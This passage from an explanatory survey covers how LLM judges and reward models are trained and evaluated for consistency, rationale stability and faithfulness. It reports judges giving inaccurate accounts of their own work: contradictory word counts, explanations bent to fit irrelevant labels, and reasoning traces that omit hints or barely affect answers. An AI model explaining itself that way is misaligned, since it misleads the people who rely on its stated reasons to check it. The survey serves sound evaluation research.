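A run that breaks the required format earns −5 instead. No part of the reward depends on whether B is the better answer. The bonus for similar rationales likewise rewards the judge for giving its usual reasons, whether or not they are good.

### Can a judge become uniformly wrong?

One objection is that this reward reinforces whichever verdicts the judge already tends to give. If the judge usually picks the worse answer, its label will usually be wrong too, and every training round will make the mistake more common.

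Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a judge gives its more common verdict in 70% of runs on each of 100 comparisons, and that verdict is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. A single run is then right 62% of the time. If training makes the judge give its more common verdict every time, accuracy rises to 80%. But the judge now gets the other 20 comparisons wrong on every run, where it used to get them right 30% of the time, and rerunning it no longer shows that those verdicts were uncertain.

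*ConsistRM* did better. Its labels matched human preferences 80.25% of the time at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps. Qwen3-8B's average score over five test sets rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after conventional training on human labels. The method also made the smaller Qwen3-4B less sensitive to order, raising the share of RewardBench pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 69.7% to 74.2%.

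Training with simpler rewards for self-agreement did show signs of the problem. Training Qwen3-8B on a plain majority vote raised its average to 71.7 but lowered its score on RMB, one of the five test sets, from 78.8 to 74.2. Liang and colleagues blame labels that became increasingly biased late in training. When they removed the memory of earlier labels from *ConsistRM*, the average fell to 70.4, slightly below that of the untrained model. When they instead replaced the bonus for similar rationales with one based on the judge's confidence in each token it generated, the average over two test sets fell from 68.2 to 65.4. They attribute this drop to the judge learning to be confident and wrong.

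So the danger is real, and the memory seems to limit it. It is less clear how well the method would work without any human labels. Liang and colleagues describe it as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to remove from the training data every comparison that the untrained model judged correctly in all eight runs, which a developer without labels could not do. The 91.5% is also an average, so it doesn't show what happened to the comparisons that the judge mostly got wrong at first, which matter most for the objection.

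### Removing circular verdicts from training data

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, and the small judge may then learn the larger one's contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by filtering the verdicts before training. Their larger judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 models' answers to each question two at a time, in both orders.

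For each question, the method draws an arrow from the loser of every pair of answers to the winner, or arrows both ways if the verdicts in the two orders conflict. It then looks for groups in which every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Within each group, it ranks the answers by their number of wins and discards every verdict that doesn't fit this ranking.

Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A, whichever answer is shown first. The four answers form a group because these wins include a cycle from A through B, C and D back to A. A and B have two wins each, while C and D have one each. The method treats answers with equal wins as tied, so it discards the verdicts between A and B and between C and D. It also discards D's win over A, because A has more wins. Three of the six pairs remain.

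The filter kept about 80% of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues trained one set of small Qwen judges on all of the data and another on the filtered data. The share of answers in circular groups was 64.3% for the first set and 50.5% for the second. Removing 20% of the verdicts at random had little effect, so the drop depended on which verdicts were removed, not just how many.

These percentages are much higher than the cycle rates in other studies because they count answers rather than triples, and because conflicts between the two orders can create a circular group. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly but changes its verdict on the best and the worst when they swap places. That one conflict among 21 pairs puts all seven answers in a circular group.

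The filter made the judges considerably more consistent, but their agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. This is to be expected, because the filter checks verdicts only against each other and so would not remove a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers.

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) has nearly the opposite aim. It trains a judge to match the spread of human verdicts instead of a single one, because people often disagree about which answer is better. If readers split 60–40 over two poems, a judge that matched them perfectly would also split 60–40, and two of its runs would disagree 48% of the time. Training that judge to agree with itself would make its verdicts steadier by removing accurate information about how readers disagree.

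## Different rationales for the same verdict

A judge can return the same verdict on every run and still explain it differently each time. Rationale stability measures how often repeated runs give the same reasons for the same item. The result depends heavily on the criterion for counting two rationales as the same. Rationale stability differs from "Rationale Consistency", a score from Wang and colleagues (whose study included the Tips example) that compares a judge's reasons with a person's.

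### Four levels of sameness

Suppose a judge compares the two Tips ads five times and picks B every time, with these invented rationales.

| Run | Rationale | Evidence cited | Reasons | Decisive reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's four slogans run past 100 characters, which rules it out. A also never names Tips. | Four slogans, missing name | Too long, product not named | Too long |
| 2 | The length of A's four slogans disqualifies it. It leaves out the product's name as well. | Four slogans, missing name | Too long, product not named | Too long |
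| 3 | A never names Tips, so it fails as an ad. Its four slogans are also over the limit. | Four slogans, missing name | Too long, product not named | Product not named |
| 4 | A's four slogans pull in different directions, and with no mention of Tips, nothing ties them together. | Four slogans, missing name | Disjointed | Disjointed |
| 5 | A's hashtags push it over the limit, which rules it out. It also never names Tips. | Hashtags, missing name | Too long, product not named | Too long |

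Rationales can be compared by their wording, the evidence they cite, the reasons they give, or which reason was decisive. The strictest test is identical wording, which no two of these rationales share. The verdict is the same in every run, but the most common rationale appears in only 20% of runs when rationales are matched by wording, 80% by evidence, 80% by reasons and 60% by decisive reason.

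Two rationales can cite the same evidence but give different reasons, as runs 1 and 4 do, or give the same reasons but cite different evidence, as runs 1 and 5 do. Both patterns occur in *LiTEx* (2025), a study of how people explain whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, while the other explained that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska.

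Which level matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone revising ad A mainly needs the list of reasons, but someone predicting how the judge would treat a short ad that omits the product's name needs to know which reason was decisive. That ad might win if length matters most and lose if the name does.

Researchers have measured overlap in evidence and in reasons, though not always for judges. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) had GPT-5.1 write three reports on each of 74 environmental events and compared the permit conditions the reports cited. It used the Jaccard index, the number of items both texts cite divided by the number either cites. Runs 1 and 5 above share one piece of evidence out of three, so their index is 33%. The overlap between repeated reports is a repeat baseline for citations, just as repeated verdicts are in tests of rewording.

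Reasons are harder to compare than verdicts because the same reason can be worded in different ways. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 splits a judge's critique into separate claims and scores each one against each claim in a human critique. The score runs from 0 for a missing or contradictory point to 1 for the same concrete point. Under its instructions, "agreement only on which response is better is not a rationale match". The same method could compare two runs of one judge, but researchers would also need to rerun the matching model because its scores may vary between runs.

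### What *The Stability Trap* tested

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) measured rationale stability and verdict agreement in the same runs. Shergadwala built two synthetic human resources applications, one that turned notes about an employee into a performance review and one that turned a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement".

Gemini 3 Pro invented 50 employee profiles for the first application and 30 for the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a text for every profile, which gave 320 outputs. The same four models, all now old, then each judged all 320 outputs.

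For each application, the judges answered eight "objective" yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text stayed within its word limit, and seven "subjective" ones, such as whether its tone was constructive. They wrote a brief justification before each answer. The rationale in this study is that displayed justification, not a hidden reasoning trace.

Every judge ran at temperature 0 and evaluated each output 90 times, in batches of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs. Shergadwala calculated rationale stability in four steps.

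1. Software extracts the core claim from each justification. For a word limit, it takes the number, such as "155" from "The text contains 155 words". For most questions about specific passages, it takes the words in quotation marks. For the rest, it keeps the whole statement but drops punctuation and common words.
2. A small language model converts each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
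3. A clustering program called DBSCAN groups claims whose embeddings are very close together.
4. The size of the largest group, divided by the number of runs, is the rationale stability for that question and output.

If group $c$ contains $n_c$ of the $N$ runs, then

$$R = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Rationale stability is one minus the flip rate, calculated on groups of rationales instead of verdicts. For example, if a judge counts 155 words in four of ten runs, 160 in three, 148 in two and 171 in one, and each number forms its own group, the rationale stability is 40%.

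### Steady verdicts with varying justifications

Average verdict agreement was above 99% for both applications and both types of question, but rationale stability ranged from 19% to 99%. The table shows selected questions, with results from all 90 runs averaged over the judges and the models that wrote the texts.

| Question | What the software compared | Verdict agreement | Rationale stability |
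|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review within 200 words? | Number | 99.6% | 19.4% |
| Is the vision statement within 500 words? | Number | 99.99% | 29.8% |
| Does the vision statement feel "action-oriented"? | Whole statement | 100% | 35.2% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | Whole statement | 100% | 46.5% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | Whole statement | 100% | 76.0% |
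| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | Whole statement | 99.95% | 83.3% |
| Does the review include two project examples word for word? | Quotation | 100% | 95.9% |
| Does the section on growth open with the required phrase? | Quotation | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Earlier studies of question answering found that the models' text changes between runs at temperature 0 far more often than the outcome does. These results suggest the same is true of judges.

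The questions probably explain much of the near-perfect verdict agreement. The judges were checking texts written to meet the listed requirements, so "Yes" was usually the obvious answer, and a judge that answered "Yes" without reading would give the same verdict every time. Shergadwala raises this possibility too. Verdicts are less consistent when judges compare two similar answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times on only 80% of the prompts.

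Like the flip rate, rationale stability depends on the number of runs. With the 200-word limit, it fell from 33.4% in the batch of 5 runs to 19.4% over all 90 runs.

### Two word counts, one verdict

Suppose a judge's rationale gives the length of a review as 155 words on one run and 160 on the next. Both counts support the verdict that the review is within 200 words, and for the same reason. But the evidence differs, and at most one of the counts is right. If the review has 158 words, both counts are wrong and the verdict is still correct.

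The 19.4% therefore means that the particular number in a justification is unreliable, not that the judges kept changing their reason for passing a review. This is a real problem for anyone who takes the number as a fact, and it is more serious when the text is close to its limit. A miscount of five words doesn't matter for a review of 158 words, but it could reverse the verdict on one of 198.

Shergadwala says that the judges invented inconsistent word counts to justify decisions they had already made. The order of writing doesn't support this, because each judge wrote its justification before its answer. Repeated runs can't settle whether the count influenced the answer, which is a question about faithfulness. Shergadwala recommends counting words with ordinary software and using judges only for questions that software can't answer, which is sound advice either way.

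### Two examples of one reason

The 35.2% for "action-oriented" language is harder to interpret. Shergadwala reports that judges cited different words on different runs, such as "transform" on one and "lead" on another. If the vision statement contains both words, the rationales give different but fair examples of the same reason, that the statement uses energetic verbs. A person asked twice for an example might also pick a different one each time.

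The clustering threshold can make a change of phrasing count as a difference in rationale. DBSCAN treats two claims as neighbours if the cosine distance between their embeddings is at most 0.05, where 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Shergadwala chose this strict threshold so that "155" and "156", whose embeddings are very similar, would count as different. The same threshold applied to sentences about tone and style, where rephrasing could easily exceed it. Shergadwala doesn't report having people check whether the groups matched real differences in reasoning.

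The results suggest that phrasing did matter. If the groups of rationales stayed the same, the largest group's share of all 90 runs could not exceed the average share of the largest group in each batch, weighted by batch size. On whether the review was valid JSON (a data format), that average was 77.4%, but the share over all 90 runs was 87.8%. This is probably because DBSCAN links neighbours in chains, so it can group two claims that are far apart if enough other claims lie between them. More runs provide more of these links, so some rationales that counted as different in a small batch were probably just different phrasings. Chaining can also merge rationales that really do differ, so the grouping can either overstate or understate the differences.

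The measure also compares different things depending on the question, using evidence for numbers and quotations and something closer to wording for whole statements. It would count two justifications as the same if they quoted the same phrase for different reasons, but might count them as different if they gave the same reason in different words. The stability of over 90% for most checks of specified text is unsurprising, since the question specifies what to quote.

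Shergadwala attributes low stability on subjective questions to judges having to pick examples from many possible words. This explanation fits the "action-oriented" question but not the one about absolute terms, because a review that avoids "always" and "never" has no such words to pick. The jargon question is also about the absence of certain words, yet its rationale stability was 30 points higher.

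Shergadwala concludes that steady verdicts can hide "fragile reasoning". The evidence is strong for word counts, because contradictory counts can't all be right. The evidence for tone and style shows only that the justifications varied, and much of that variation may have been harmless. The published figures for rationale stability are averages over all four judges, so a single erratic judge could account for part of the variation.

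### How much people's reasons vary

People who agree on an answer often give different reasons for it too. *LiTEx* sorted the explanations for 1,002 pairs of sentences into eight types, such as relying on the meaning of a word or on everyday knowledge. Each pair had three explanations of the same answer, and for 61.2% of the pairs these included more than one type. Two trained annotators sorted a separate sample with an agreement (kappa) of 0.862, so people can apply the types consistently.

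This compares different people, whereas measuring rationale stability requires comparing one judge with itself. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) comes closer, because the same five people answered each question twice, once about a written description and once about a picture. Among pairs of explanations for the same answer that were clear enough to classify, the reason changed in 157 (40%) and stayed similar in 234. But the evidence had changed too, and the researchers had selected questions on which the pattern of disagreement shifted, so a plain repeat would probably produce less variation.

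The results from *LiTEx* also offer some support for using embedding distance to compare reasoning, because explanations were less similar on average when they covered more types of reason. When GPT-4o sorted explanations by type, it matched the human label for only 58.3% of them, while a much smaller model trained for the task reached 70.2%. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses one to measure rationale stability should first check its labels against those of human readers.

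People can also give the same type of reason for different answers. In one example from *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), two people gave different answers even though both relied on the first sentence not mentioning something.

### When the verdict changes too

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) looked at the reasoning behind opposite conclusions. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, since a split court suggests a hard question. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs: three on the facts and one for each side's strongest arguments. It also changed the names to make models less likely to recognise the case.

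GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then decided each case 20 times at temperature 0. They reasoned step by step and were then asked, in a second request, which party should win. Claude gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%.

These percentages count every question on which at least one of the 20 runs disagreed with the rest, which is a strict test. A model that gives its usual answer 97% of the time on every question would fail it on about 46% of them. On many of the questions where GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable, nearly all the runs agreed, so a single rerun would have changed the answer on a much smaller share of questions.

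A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. None of the legal analysis was unsound, and the answers differed because the model "weighed arguments or interests differently in different runs". In one case about commercial speech, the law allowed a restriction only if it was no more extensive than necessary. The models upheld or rejected the restriction depending on whether they found that it met this standard. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme don't say how many pairs the expert read, so this is a useful observation rather than a measured rate.

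Opposite verdicts can come with very similar rationales. Each run had the same facts and the same arguments from both sides, so two opposed analyses could cite the same evidence, discuss the same considerations, and differ only in which consideration was decisive. A method that measured overlap in evidence might rate such a pair as nearly identical despite their opposite verdicts.

The expert's finding also makes it hard to call either answer a mistake. The real judges had disagreed about these cases, and the models matched the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time. But the models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, so they weren't just guessing. Either analysis could mislead a user, because it would look like a competent argument for a settled conclusion.

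Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, a reasoning model, on 50 of the questions, and it gave conflicting answers on 28% of them with its temperature fixed at 1. These findings are about models from 2024, and newer models look steadier on a different legal task. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models rescore 15 items from Thai bar exam essays three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. But scoring an essay is different from deciding a close case, and these figures cover only the scores, not whether the models' reasons changed.

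### Measurements in generative reward models

Few studies have measured how much the rationales of generative reward models overlap from one run to the next. The effect of rewording is even less clear, because the main studies of reworded instructions compared only verdicts. Most of the evidence is indirect.

Two training methods depend on variation among rationales. Sun and colleagues sample several judgments of the same item and, when more than one reaches the correct verdict, train the judge to prefer the better justified ones. This works only if the rationales for correct verdicts differ. Liang and colleagues give a bonus for similar rationales, based on a ranking of the rationales. Some rationale always ranks first, whether the batch is nearly uniform or very mixed, so the bonus doesn't measure how stable the rationales are.

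Other studies look at rubrics, the lists of criteria that some judges use. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) generated its rubrics five times and got a different set each time, but the standard deviation of the resulting accuracy was only about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Each run also used a different sample of human preferences, so rerunning was not the only reason the rubrics varied. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee similar verdicts. Two judges that are each right on 80% of comparisons can disagree on up to 40% of them if their mistakes are on different items.

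*RUBAS* (2026) compared the scores produced by different rubrics for judging the safety of AI agents. When GPT-5.1 generated rubrics five times, the scores differed by a weighted average of 0.1203, which the study treats as stable. The difference between scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics and scores from versions revised by people was 0.1147, so on this measure, generating a rubric again changed the scores about as much as having a person revise it.

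Rubrics with explicit weights could make the decisive reason easier to compare between runs. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, built a generative reward model for comparing images that writes rubrics of this kind. For each comparison, the model writes a set of criteria with weights that add up to 1, then scores both images on each criterion from 0 to 4. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$ are the two scores, image A wins when

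$$\sum_i w_i\,(s_i^A - s_i^B) > 0$$

Each term in the sum is one criterion's contribution to the result. The criterion that contributes most in the winner's favour is the decisive reason, which is usually hard to extract from ordinary prose.

If the weights vary between runs, a small difference can change the verdict. Suppose image A scores 4 for following the prompt and 2 for realism, while image B scores 2 and 4. With a weight of 0.55 on following the prompt and 0.45 on realism, A wins by 0.2. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.2, although the criteria and scores are the same.

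In the last stage of training, Kan and colleagues hold the rubric fixed and reward the model only for how it scores the images, so this stage does not directly teach the model to write the same rubric each time. When the finished model judges a new pair, it writes its own rubric again.

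## Whether a rationale is correct and whether it is faithful

A judge could give the same bad reasons on every run, so researchers look at three other properties of a rationale. It is correct if its reasons are true and matter to the comparison. It supports the verdict if someone who accepted the reasons would reach the same conclusion. It is faithful if the reasons reflect what produced the verdict.

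A rationale can be true, faithful, or a good reason for the verdict without being all three. If a judge picks answer B because it is longer and writes "B is longer", the rationale is true and faithful, but length is usually a poor reason to prefer an answer.

### Stable but unfaithful, faithful but unstable

Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two answers and always writes that the winner is more accurate. In one comparison, B is both longer and more accurate. On every run, the judge picks B and gives the same rationale, which is true and supports the verdict. But the judge picks B only because it is longer. If someone added enough filler to make A longer, the judge would pick A and write that A was more accurate.

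Suppose a different judge picks one requirement at random on each run and checks both Tips ads against it. On some runs it looks for the product's name, and on others it counts characters. B wins either way. The rationale varies from run to run, but each version accurately describes the check that decided that run.

Rewarding a judge for similar rationales, as *ConsistRM* does, therefore doesn't make them faithful.

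### Matching a judge's reasons to an expert's

Wang and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured the correctness of judges' reasons by comparing them with those of human experts. The experts' reasons came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained why they preferred one answer to another.

1. GPT-5 splits each expert's explanation into separate points and drops vague or repeated ones. The researchers keep comparisons with three to seven points.
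2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict.
3. A matching model, Qwen3 Plus, scores each of the judge's reasons against each of the expert's points, from 0 for a missing, contradictory or generic reason to 1 for a full match.
4. Software pairs reasons with points so that the total score is as high as possible. It uses each reason and each point at most once, so one broad remark can't earn credit for several points.
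5. The total is divided by the number of expert points.

If $S_k$ is the total for comparison $k$ and $H_k$ is the number of expert points, the score over $N$ comparisons is

$$\text{Rationale Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Despite its name, Rationale Consistency measures agreement with people. A judge that gave the same irrelevant reasons every time would have perfectly stable rationales but a Rationale Consistency of 0.

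In the Tips example, the expert made four points: A never names the product, A uses hashtags, A breaks the length limit, and B leaves out the "in advance" idea. The o3 model matched every point except the hashtags, for a score of 75%. The smaller o3-mini matched none, although it chose the same ad. One of o3's three matches was a weakness in B, the ad it preferred, so a judge's score goes up when it notices what the expert noticed, whether or not the point supports its verdict.

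The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. Over the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The scores barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead. The models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

A judge can score 0.4 even if all its reasons are correct, because a true reason that the expert left out earns nothing, and a judge limited to five reasons can't match all seven points of a thorough expert. *LiTEx* found that people who agree on an answer often explain it differently, so a second expert might also score well below 1. The differences between models' scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

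Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue a different goal later. The study doesn't test for such a goal, and o3-mini's praise for emoji is evidence only that its reasons were shallow.

Even "right for the wrong reasons" goes a little beyond the evidence, because a low score shows that the stated reasons were poor, but not that they produced the verdict. o3-mini may have identified the missing product name in its hidden reasoning trace and then displayed a poor list.

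### Training on verdicts can make reasons worse

When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 judge only on whether its verdicts were right, its Rationale Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the expert's reasons, and Rationale Consistency rose to 0.37. That rise is unsurprising, since the training reward was very close to the test. The earlier decline matters more, because developers usually train judges on verdicts alone.

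Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found the same pattern with a different measure. Their "spurious correctness" rate is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the main reasons in a reference rationale. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they instead rewarded the model only if both its verdict and its rationale passed, accuracy was 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%.

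The comparison between different companies' models is less convincing because Gemini 3 Pro, which had the lowest rate of spurious correctness (5.6%), also wrote the reference rationales and graded the matches. On two of the three test sets, it wrote the references after seeing the right answer, so those references are justifications for a known conclusion.

Lai and colleagues also used two judges of almost equal accuracy as reward models for training a chat model. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the chat model kept improving on outside tests. With RRM-32B, whose spurious correctness rate was 59.0%, the chat model's performance collapsed. Only the verdicts affected the training, so the quality of a judge's reasons may partly indicate whether its verdicts will stay accurate on new answers. But the comparison covers only one pair of judges, and they differ in many other ways.

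### Do the reasons support the verdict?

A rationale can differ from an expert's and still be valid. Sun and colleagues therefore avoid reference rationales. Their method, DECERT, treats a rationale as a certificate, an argument that should establish the verdict by itself, and gives it three scores between 0 and 1.

The soundness score measures whether a rationale's claims are supported. Software splits the rationale into claims and records which claims depend on which. A model trained to decide whether one text follows from another then checks each claim against the evidence cited for it and the claims it builds on. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim it depends on. For example, a rationale might say that B follows the brief better because only B names the product. If A also names it, that claim is false and the conclusion fails too.

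Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important issues. A language model reads the request and both answers, but not the rationale, and lists up to six such issues, each with a weight. The score is the weighted share that the rationale addresses with sound claims.

Decision support measures whether the stated reasons are enough to settle the comparison. For general questions, DECERT weights correctness and instruction following at 0.30 each, completeness at 0.25 and clarity at 0.15. Suppose a rationale for A establishes that A is better on correctness and instruction following but does not address completeness or clarity. DECERT scores the worst case, in which B is fully better on both. A still wins by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the reasons are enough. If the rationale had established only that A was more correct, the worst case would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the verdict would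 not follow.

In general, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $L_k$ the lowest value for A that the rationale leaves open, from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). For a verdict in favour of A,

$$S_{\text{decision}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sum_k w_k L_k\right)$$

which gives 0.6 and 0.3 in the two cases above. The overall quality of the rationale is the geometric mean of the three scores:

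$$Q = \left(S_{\text{sound}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{decision}}\right)^{1/3}$$

A very low score therefore lowers $Q$ more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a $Q$ of about 0.43, whereas their average is 0.63.

To turn these scores into training data, Sun and colleagues collect eight judgments of each comparison, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They rank every judgment with a correct verdict above every judgment with a wrong one, and use $Q$ to rank judgments within each group. The highest- and lowest-ranked judgments form a training pair if the eight include both right and wrong verdicts, or if all eight verdicts are right and the two judgments' scores differ enough. If all eight are wrong, the researchers discard them.

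The judge first learns to imitate top-ranked judgments. Further training on 8,000 pairs of judgments then makes the better judgment in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. In about 3,000 of these pairs both verdicts are correct, so the judge can learn which judgment to prefer only from the reasons given.

The table shows how often two judges picked the right answer in both orders on HelpSteer3.

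| Judge | Before training | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 53.8% | 62.9% |

The largest gain, 14.8 points for Llama, overstates what checking rationales adds because it compares the trained judge with an untrained one. Of those points, 8.9 came from imitation, in which Llama was partly copying the stronger GPT-4o. Adding the pairs with two correct verdicts to training on verdicts alone gives a better estimate. It raised accuracy in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on the test set RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. Some of that improvement may reflect the extra training data, but it is notable because the training included nothing about the order of the answers.

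The rationales improved too. The share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow from what came before fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 comparisons to change an important issue, for example by correcting an error. Llama's rationale reflected the change in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after.

This is good evidence that the trained judge's reasons depend on the answers it reads, but not that its verdict depends on those reasons. Sun and colleagues say that their results don't establish faithfulness. The judge that always picks the longer answer could describe a corrected error accurately without changing its verdict.

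### Changing labels that shouldn't matter

A test of faithfulness has to change something that might influence the judge and check whether the verdict and the explanation change. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed labels that said whether a summary came from a language model or from older software. In most of their tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so the labels gave no useful information about quality.

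Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared the summaries with no labels, with labels, with the labels swapped, and with an official-looking but meaningless badge. In a further test, each judge gave a verdict with swapped labels and then saw the correct labels. With the standard instruction, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. No condition had a judge reconsider without new labels, so some verdicts may have changed because the judge was asked again.

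Tapwal and colleagues then checked whether the wording of the explanation moved towards the swapped labels even when the verdict stayed the same. Mistral 7B's explanations matched the label in about 43% of these cases, Llama 3.1 8B's in 25% to 35%, and the other three judges' in 10% or less. So at least two judges seem to have adjusted their explanations to fit information that didn't change their verdicts.

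The study's figures for how much the explanations changed are also hard to believe. The average change was between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. The change is calculated as $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two explanations. A change of 0.75 therefore means a cosine of −0.5, with the embeddings pointing in largely opposite directions. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be far more alike than that.

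The standard instruction also put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. Under an alternative instruction, the judges wrote notes with quotations, fixed them, and only then scored the summaries. With this instruction, correcting the labels changed just 5% to 22% of verdicts, but the judges declared a tie on 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs. A tie is reasonable for two paraphrases, but the test doesn't show how well the method would work on answers that differ in content.

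Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable explanation must ignore irrelevant labels, but that ignoring them doesn't prove the explanation is faithful. An explanation that follows a label can also be faithful if the label influenced the judge. Unfaithfulness is clearest when a label changes the verdict but the explanation gives the summaries' content as the reason. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs. They also warn that their measures of explanations depend on the scoring method.

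### Interrupting the reasoning

Another way to test faithfulness is to stop a model partway through its reasoning trace and make it answer. If the answer is already settled after a few words, the rest of the trace can't have changed it much. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this idea into a score. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens of its trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

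$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A judge that gives B a 97% chance after ten tokens, and still does after 300, would score close to 0.

They also measured sufficiency, which is close to support. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the trace with the answer removed and predicts the answer, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the two predictions match.

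Yu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers. The score for causal importance fell on 19 of them, and the score for sufficiency fell on 17. On puzzles where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. Where either score ended high, the model that reasoned first did better by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training therefore seems to have kept the model's reasoning useful mainly on puzzles it needed reasoning to solve.

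Two remedies worked. One was to show the model some traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before the main training. The other was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which improved the traces without lowering accuracy.

These were small models solving puzzles, so the results may not carry over to judges. But developers also train judges on verdicts alone, and a judge that can guess the winner before writing a rationale has little need for one. Still, a low score wouldn't prove that the stated reasons are false. A judge might immediately notice that an ad is too long, decide its verdict on that basis, and then give that same reason in its rationale.

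### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Much of the evidence that models write unfaithful reasoning comes from a different test, in which researchers plant a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) found that at least 80% of the reasoning it examined in three small models was unfaithful by this standard.

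Zaman and Srivastava argue that this standard confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't list every influence on a model's answer, so leaving one out doesn't make the rest false. They claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, not that all reasoning is faithful.

Their best evidence comes from separating the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning that it writes when the hint is present. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect through the reasoning is

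$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

Both terms use the question without the hint, so any difference between them must come from the reasoning. For the professor hint, the difference was clearly above zero in all three models, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards.

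A rationale could help produce a verdict and still badly mislead the reader. Suppose a judge is told that a senior editor prefers A, then writes a rationale praising A's accuracy, which helps lead it to choose A. The reader would not learn that the judge went looking for accuracy because of the editor. It is fair to call this rationale incomplete, but what it omits may be the main thing the reader needs to know.

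Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint. If $n$ samples gave the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, the chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 with 16 samples. For the other two models, it stayed below 0.5. It barely rose for subtler hints, such as a black square beside the suggested answer.

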